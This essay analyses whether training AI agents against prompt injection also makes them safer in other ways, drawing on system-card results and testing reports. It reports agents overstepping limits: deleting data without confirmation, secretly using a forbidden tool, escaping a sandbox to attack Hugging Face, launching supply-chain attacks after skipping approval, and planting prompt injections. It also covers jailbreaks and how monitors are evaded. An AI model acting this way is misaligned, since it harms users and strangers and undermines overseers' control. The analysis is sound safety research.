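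Ordinary users have meanwhile become more willing to give agents other tasks. Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026) dates the shift to the start of 2026. Its reporter had covered cybersecurity for years and was wary of giving agents access to her files and browser, but within about a month she was letting them sort her email and file her expenses.

### Which work can bear tight limits

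A limit on an agent tends to last when the task rarely needs what it forbids and when nobody has to attend to it constantly. Limits therefore suit some kinds of work much better than others.

| Work | Limits that cost little | Limits that cost too much |
|---|---|---|
| Coding within one project | A sandbox without passwords | A prompt for every command |
| Research on public web pages | No logins, no outgoing messages | A list of approved sites |
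| Paying regular suppliers | Approved accounts and a spending cap | A ban on payments |
| Shopping on unfamiliar sites | A price cap | A list of approved shops |
| Answering email from strangers | A ban on bulk forwarding | Trusted senders only, or no replies |

CaMeL's results fit this division, with a loss of under a tenth of tasks when tools were well prepared and half or more when they weren't. Agents doing predictable work with known tools can be restricted at little loss, but restricting open-ended work removes much of its value. Pressure for a robust model should therefore be strongest for assistants that answer strangers or shop anywhere on the web, because such an agent, if hijacked, can do harm using only the powers its job requires.

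Most of the tools people download are for software development, which suits isolation better, so the ways people use agents now may put less pressure on models than the uses their makers hope for. But a sandboxed coding agent often needs the network to install software or read documentation. Anthropic says that anything requiring such access breaks the isolation, and each exception a developer adds gives an attacker another way in or out.

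### The usage data that would settle it

A company could measure how much a limit reduces an agent's usefulness by giving new customers different default limits at random and comparing how many tasks they finish, how many remove the limit, how many renew, and how much harm occurs. Comparing people who chose their own settings can't show this, because they differ in other ways too. To detect a fall in renewals from 80% to 78%, the company would need about 6,500 customers in each group. Anthropic has already analysed some 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people, so coding agents have enough users for this experiment.

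For other work, the most useful figures would be how often users of Lockdown Mode switch it off for a chat, how often people raise a spending cap after hitting it, and how many abandon a task when the agent refuses a site. Companies have these records but have published almost none of them. The figures would need to be broken down by type of work, since an average dominated by programmers would be little help in judging an assistant that reads email from strangers.

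## Does resistance to prompt injection make AI safer in other respects?

Users of coding agents switch off limits that slow them down, so much of the protection will have to come from better models and from checks that run without the user. If companies succeed, even a persistent outsider will almost never hijack an agent. But AI safety researchers also worry about people who use models to do harm, and about models that break their instructions when nobody is attacking them. If work on prompt injection also reduces those dangers, customers who pay for a secure agent are paying for much of AI safety too. The evidence so far suggests that testers and some safeguards are useful against more than one of these dangers, but that training a model to resist injection helps with the others much less reliably.

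### Three threats and who pays to stop them

| Threat | Source of the harm | Who is harmed | Who has a reason to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| An outsider hijacks the agent | Text planted by a third party | Mostly the user or his employer | Customers, and companies that want their business |
| A user seeks dangerous help | The user's own request | Mostly strangers | Companies that fear scandal or regulation, and the public |
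| A model acts against its instructions | Habits the model learned in training | The user, the developer or strangers | Customers if they bear the harm, otherwise the public |

The last row is complicated because the harm can fall on the customer or on somebody else. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 gives an example of each. In one test session, a user asked the model to "clean up the batch". The model then received a system reminder that deleting data required the user's explicit confirmation in the current turn. It quoted the reminder in its private reasoning, decided that the earlier request counted as confirmation, and deleted 120 jobs. A customer who lost those jobs would pay for a model that asked first.

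In the other case, Anthropic's monitoring of internal use found that a near-final version of the model had opened a web page with a command-line tool, which its instructions forbade, and hadn't told the user. The user may well have been pleased to get an answer. Anthropic says the model used such workarounds to finish the user's task, not to pursue any independent goal. Customers are unlikely to complain about misbehaviour that helps them, so they put little pressure on a company to stop it, even when it breaks a rule that exists for a good reason.

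### What carries over from one threat to another

The cleanest way to test whether resistance carries over is to train a model against one threat and measure its response to another. OpenAI researchers came close to this in *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace and colleagues, 2024). They trained GPT-3.5 to prioritize the developer's instructions over lower-ranked text, but left jailbreaks out of the training examples. The model still became up to 34% more resistant to the kinds of attack they had left out, including jailbreaks. This makes sense because a jailbreak also sets the user's instructions against the developer's, and a model that has learned which ranks higher can apply the same order. But GPT-3.5 is old and could do little as an agent, and the experiment didn't test whether the training made a model less likely to break rules on its own.

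The overlap is clearer among the organizations that do the testing. Gray Swan, which supplied the attacker program for Anthropic's prompt injection tests in coding, also ran an automated attacker against Opus 5's safeguards on requests for help with hacking. The attacker made 150 attempts at each task and completed none of the tasks. AISI helped sponsor Gray Swan's public prompt injection contest, and it also tested Opus 5 on simulated network attacks and on whether it would sabotage AI safety research. An evaluator that already has skilled staff and access to a company's models can add tests for another threat for much less than it would cost to start from scratch.

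Whether better resistance to prompt injection makes the model itself safer in other ways depends partly on what caused the improvement. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren and colleagues measured whether scores on popular safety benchmarks rise with a model's general capabilities and with the computing power used to train it. Many did, across dozens of models. Such a benchmark may in effect be measuring capability, so a company can report a higher score as safety progress when it has only built a more capable model. The researchers use "differential safety progress" for technical work that improves safety disproportionately compared with a model's other properties. They also caution that a low correlation with capability does not by itself make a benchmark good.

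By this measure, prompt injection is a reasonable thing to work on. In the public contest, resistance had only a weak link to capability, so companies can't assume that each new model will be more resistant. But the weak link also removes one reason to expect more resistant models to be safer in other respects. If general capability made models harder to hijack, better at refusing and more obedient, all three would improve together, but the contest measured only how hard models were to hijack.

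### Claude Opus 5 on all three threats

Anthropic's system card for Opus 5 covers all three for several models. The table's first row gives the share of attempts in which an outsider hijacked the browser agent when it had no extra safeguards. The next two rows give the share of harmful requests that the model did not refuse, and the last row comes from AISI.

| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 | Mythos 5 |
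|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider: browser attacks that succeeded | 31.5% | 3.7% | 0.9% | 29.7% |
| User: malicious coding requests not refused | 10.6% | 11.0% | 7.6% | 9.8% |
| User: malicious computer tasks not refused | 18.3% | 6.3% | 15.3% | 14.3% |
| Model: continued sabotaging safety research | 0.8% | 0.1% | no figure | 13.6% |

The models rank differently in each row. Opus 5 was much harder to hijack than Opus 4.8, but the two refused malicious coding requests about equally often. That test ran each of 61 requests, such as writing malware, ten times, and the models differed by about three of the 610 runs. Opus 5 refused many more harmful tasks on a computer screen, particularly compiling information about private individuals or forging documents. It did slightly worse on ordinary harmful requests without a system prompt, giving unsafe answers 3.7% of the time, compared with 2.5% for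 Opus 4.8.

Sonnet 5 was the hardest model to hijack in the browser and refused the most malicious coding requests, which seems to suggest that resistance to prompt injection carries over to other kinds of safety. But it also completed only 91.6% of the legitimate security tasks in the same coding test, compared with 99.8% for both Opus models, so part of its caution was a general reluctance to do security work.

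The last row shows results from a test in which AISI gave each model a record of it apparently starting to undermine AI safety research, then checked whether it continued. Opus 5 continued in 2 of 1,482 samples. Mythos 5 was 17 times as likely to continue as Opus 4.8, although attackers hijacked the two about equally often in the browser. AISI warned that all the models could tell its tests from real use when prompted to try, and Opus 5 was the best at it, so a good score may not predict behaviour outside the test.

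In Anthropic's own audit, an AI investigator held about 3,200 sessions with each model, using simulated users and sometimes real tools, and another model graded the behaviour. Opus 5 cooperated with misuse less than any other model in the comparison and took far fewer reckless actions, but it ignored explicit constraints about as often as Opus 4.8 and slightly more often than Mythos 5. Anthropic's monitoring of internal use also found that Opus 5 tried to bypass safety classifiers or network restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of its outputs. This was about as often as Mythos 5 did, although attackers had succeeded eight times as often against Mythos 5 in the browser.

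This result is less surprising than it looks, because training against prompt injection teaches a model to disregard orders from the wrong source. A model can be very good at that and still interpret its owner's instructions loosely. In the case of the 120 deleted jobs, the order came from the right source, and the model interpreted it in a way that allowed deletion.

Protection against one threat can even weaken protection against another. The classifiers that stop people from using Opus 5 for hacking send some requests to Opus 4.8 instead, and this made agents easier to hijack in some tests. When Anthropic repeated its audit with these classifiers on, the combined system behaved slightly worse than Opus 5 alone on several measures. Anthropic still considers the combination safer because Opus 4.8 is less capable and so gives less help to people with bad intentions.

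These comparisons can't isolate the effect of injection training, since a new model differs from the old one in its data, size and much else. A company could isolate it by making two copies of a partly trained model, giving one injection training and the other ordinary training of the same length, and running all the tests in the table on both. If the copy with injection training also ignored fewer constraints, that would be much better evidence of carry-over than any comparison between products.

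### Two incidents without an outside attacker

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills with some safeguards switched off, agents escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents were looking for solutions to the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the agents' actions as misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks.

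OpenAI blames a rare combination of impossible tasks, models that kept working for a very long time, and messages between agents that drew others away from their goal. The 198 tasks that no model had ever solved made up 22% of the 898-task test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on a message board they had improvised. OpenAI also found that earlier training had rewarded agents for reaching answers by unintended routes, and that probing for such routes increased during one of the training runs.

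OpenAI does not list text planted by an outsider among the causes. The messages between agents most resembled prompt injection, because an agent that read them could abandon its own task, as it might after reading a hostile web page. A model trained to treat such messages as information instead of orders might have been harder to recruit. But the agents that started the board were not following anyone, and injection training would not have removed the rewards that trained models to look for unintended routes.

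The incident also provides the best evidence that some safeguards carry over. A check on an agent's actions can catch a dangerous one whether a stranger or the model's own training caused it. OpenAI ran Auto-review, the second model that judges its coding agent's commands, on records of the incident and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run examined. When OpenAI gave the models the instructions and software it uses in its products, their tendency to attack outside systems in the same test fell, in some cases by a factor of 100 or more. This supports the argument that a model which obeys the right person is easier to direct, since the product instructions encourage agents to stay within bounds. But OpenAI calls some of these experiments preliminary, and it designed them after the incident, when it knew what to look for. Researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's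 agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) expect that better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

The second case is harder to reconcile with the idea that resistance to prompt injection carries over to other kinds of safety. On 28 September 2026 AISI reported that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people's programs depend on, more often than earlier OpenAI models. AISI's summary does not mention planted text. If the simulations did contain any, some of the attacks would count as hijackings.

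Astra is also much harder to hijack than GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI says it is substantially more resistant to jailbreaks, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026). Yet it is more likely to do one kind of serious harm without authorisation. OpenAI maintains that Astra is less likely than its predecessor to violate security and safety restrictions overall, which is possible because an average over many restrictions can improve while one dangerous behaviour becomes more common.

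Astra's behaviour also makes approval prompts less reliable, since they only work if the agent waits for an answer. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, by the software security company Socket, cites independent tests, described in Astra's system card, in which the model sometimes asked for permission and then carried on without human approval.

Resistance to injection may still protect people from other companies' misbehaving agents, because an agent that ignores planted text is harder to attack whether a criminal or another agent wrote it. In separate tests in July, AISI recorded 19 actions in which agents tried to compromise real people and organisations, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents created fake identities, sent deceptive emails and planted prompt injections, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples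 of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

### A tolerable rate of fraud and harms that must not happen once

Even if training carried over perfectly, customers might stop paying for it too early. In the earlier example, a success rate of 0.1% over a million attempts cost $200,000, less than 1% of the $24 million that the product earned. A company can refund that sum every year and still prosper, so it has little reason to go much further, especially since thieves lose interest once an attack costs more than it brings in. But someone who wants to cause mass casualties won't stop at that point, because they aren't looking for a profit.

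For the worst harms, what matters is the chance of even one failure. If each of *n* actions has a chance *p* of ending in disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is roughly *n* × *p*, as long as the result is well below one. Suppose agents take 100 million potentially dangerous actions a year and a government will accept a 1% chance of a disaster. Then *p* must be below one in ten billion. To show this by testing alone, at 95% confidence, a company would need about 30 billion independent trials without a failure. OpenAI makes a related point about its tests of Astra, saying that an absence of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings.

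| | Theft from customers | Catastrophic harm |
|---|---|---|
| What a company tries to limit | Average yearly loss | Chance of a single event |
| Failure rate in the example | 0.1% may be acceptable | Less than one in ten billion |
| Can the company refund the victims? | Usually | No |
| Can testing alone show that the rate is low enough? | Yes, against known attacks | No |

Anthropic's figure of under 0.01% of outputs involving attempts to get round restrictions looks low compared with fraud rates, but over 100 million outputs it would allow up to 10,000 attempts. If one in 1,000 of those caused serious damage, there would be up to ten serious cases. Most of the attempts Anthropic describes were trivial or failed, and the proportion of serious ones is unknown.

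Companies already handle the gravest kinds of misuse differently. Anthropic treats Opus 5 as able to significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons. It protects against this with real-time classifiers, controls on who may be exempt from them, rewards for reporting jailbreaks, rapid-response plans, and security against theft of the model. It judges the remaining risk low but not negligible. Anthropic adopted these measures under its own policy on catastrophic risks, and customers mostly notice them when they block something. Similar safeguards against hacking stop Opus 5 from searching finished programs for security flaws, even for people with innocent reasons to ask.

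Besides success rate, Anthropic also judges jailbreaks for hacking by how much ability they add, how many tasks they work on, how easily someone can turn them into an attack, and how easily others can find them. The outside team Trajectory Labs spent about 100 hours on Opus 5's safeguards and completed one task with a method that Anthropic doesn't expect to work readily on other tasks. In an injection test, that would count the same as any other failure. Under Anthropic's scheme, a single method that worked on everything and spread online would be far worse than many narrow ones.

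The two standards overlap when an agent controls something dangerous. An outsider who hijacks an agent that runs part of a power grid harms both the grid's operator and everyone who depends on the grid. The operator would pay for protection against its own losses, which could be far smaller than the public's.

### What governments and charities could fund

If injection training made models refuse dangerous requests and keep to their instructions, governments and charities could leave most of that training to companies. They would still have to check that customers were demanding enough of it, and set a stricter standard where a single failure could be disastrous. The results for Opus 5 and Astra make it risky to assume that injection training has these effects. A funder that judged a company's general safety by its injection scores would have rated Astra a clear improvement on its predecessor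 and missed the increase in unsanctioned attacks.

If resistance to prompt injection does little to make AI safer in other respects, public money does more good on problems that customers have little reason to pay to fix. This supports Open Philanthropy's stated preference for studying how models misbehave when nobody is attacking them. It also supports research on misuse, though large companies already spend heavily on that because they fear scandal and regulation. The most neglected area may be misbehaviour that helps the customer but harms someone else, because neither the customer nor the company has a strong financial reason to look for it.

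The two-copy experiment would be a good use of a fairly small grant, since the result would affect how funders should divide much larger sums. A university team could run it on a small open model. Companies have less reason to pay for it, because the result would help their rivals as much as themselves, and their injection scores would look less impressive if resistance to injection turned out not to make models safer in other respects.

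Independent investigation is another gap. After the Hugging Face incident, METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, called on companies to log cases of agents misbehaving and to have the most serious ones investigated in depth, preferably by independent researchers. The Decoder reports that METR wants these investigations to identify the "motives" behind the behaviour and how training produced them. Researchers from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI examining the July incident, which they could do only because OpenAI let them in. Charities can pay investigators so they don't depend on the companies for income, but only governments can require companies to give them access.

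Governments also have a reason to contribute to work on prompt injection, even though companies pay for most of it. After Gray Swan's contest, Dziemian and colleagues gave each participating laboratory the attacks on its own models and on openly available ones, but gave the full collection to the British and American government institutes. Only the institutes could therefore examine the successful attacks on every participating company's models. AISI describes the agents' conduct in its own July tests as "precisely the kind of behaviour AISI exists to uncover". It could use the same staff and contacts to test for both hijacking and unprompted misbehaviour, provided it reported the results separately and its funding did not depend on the companies it tests.
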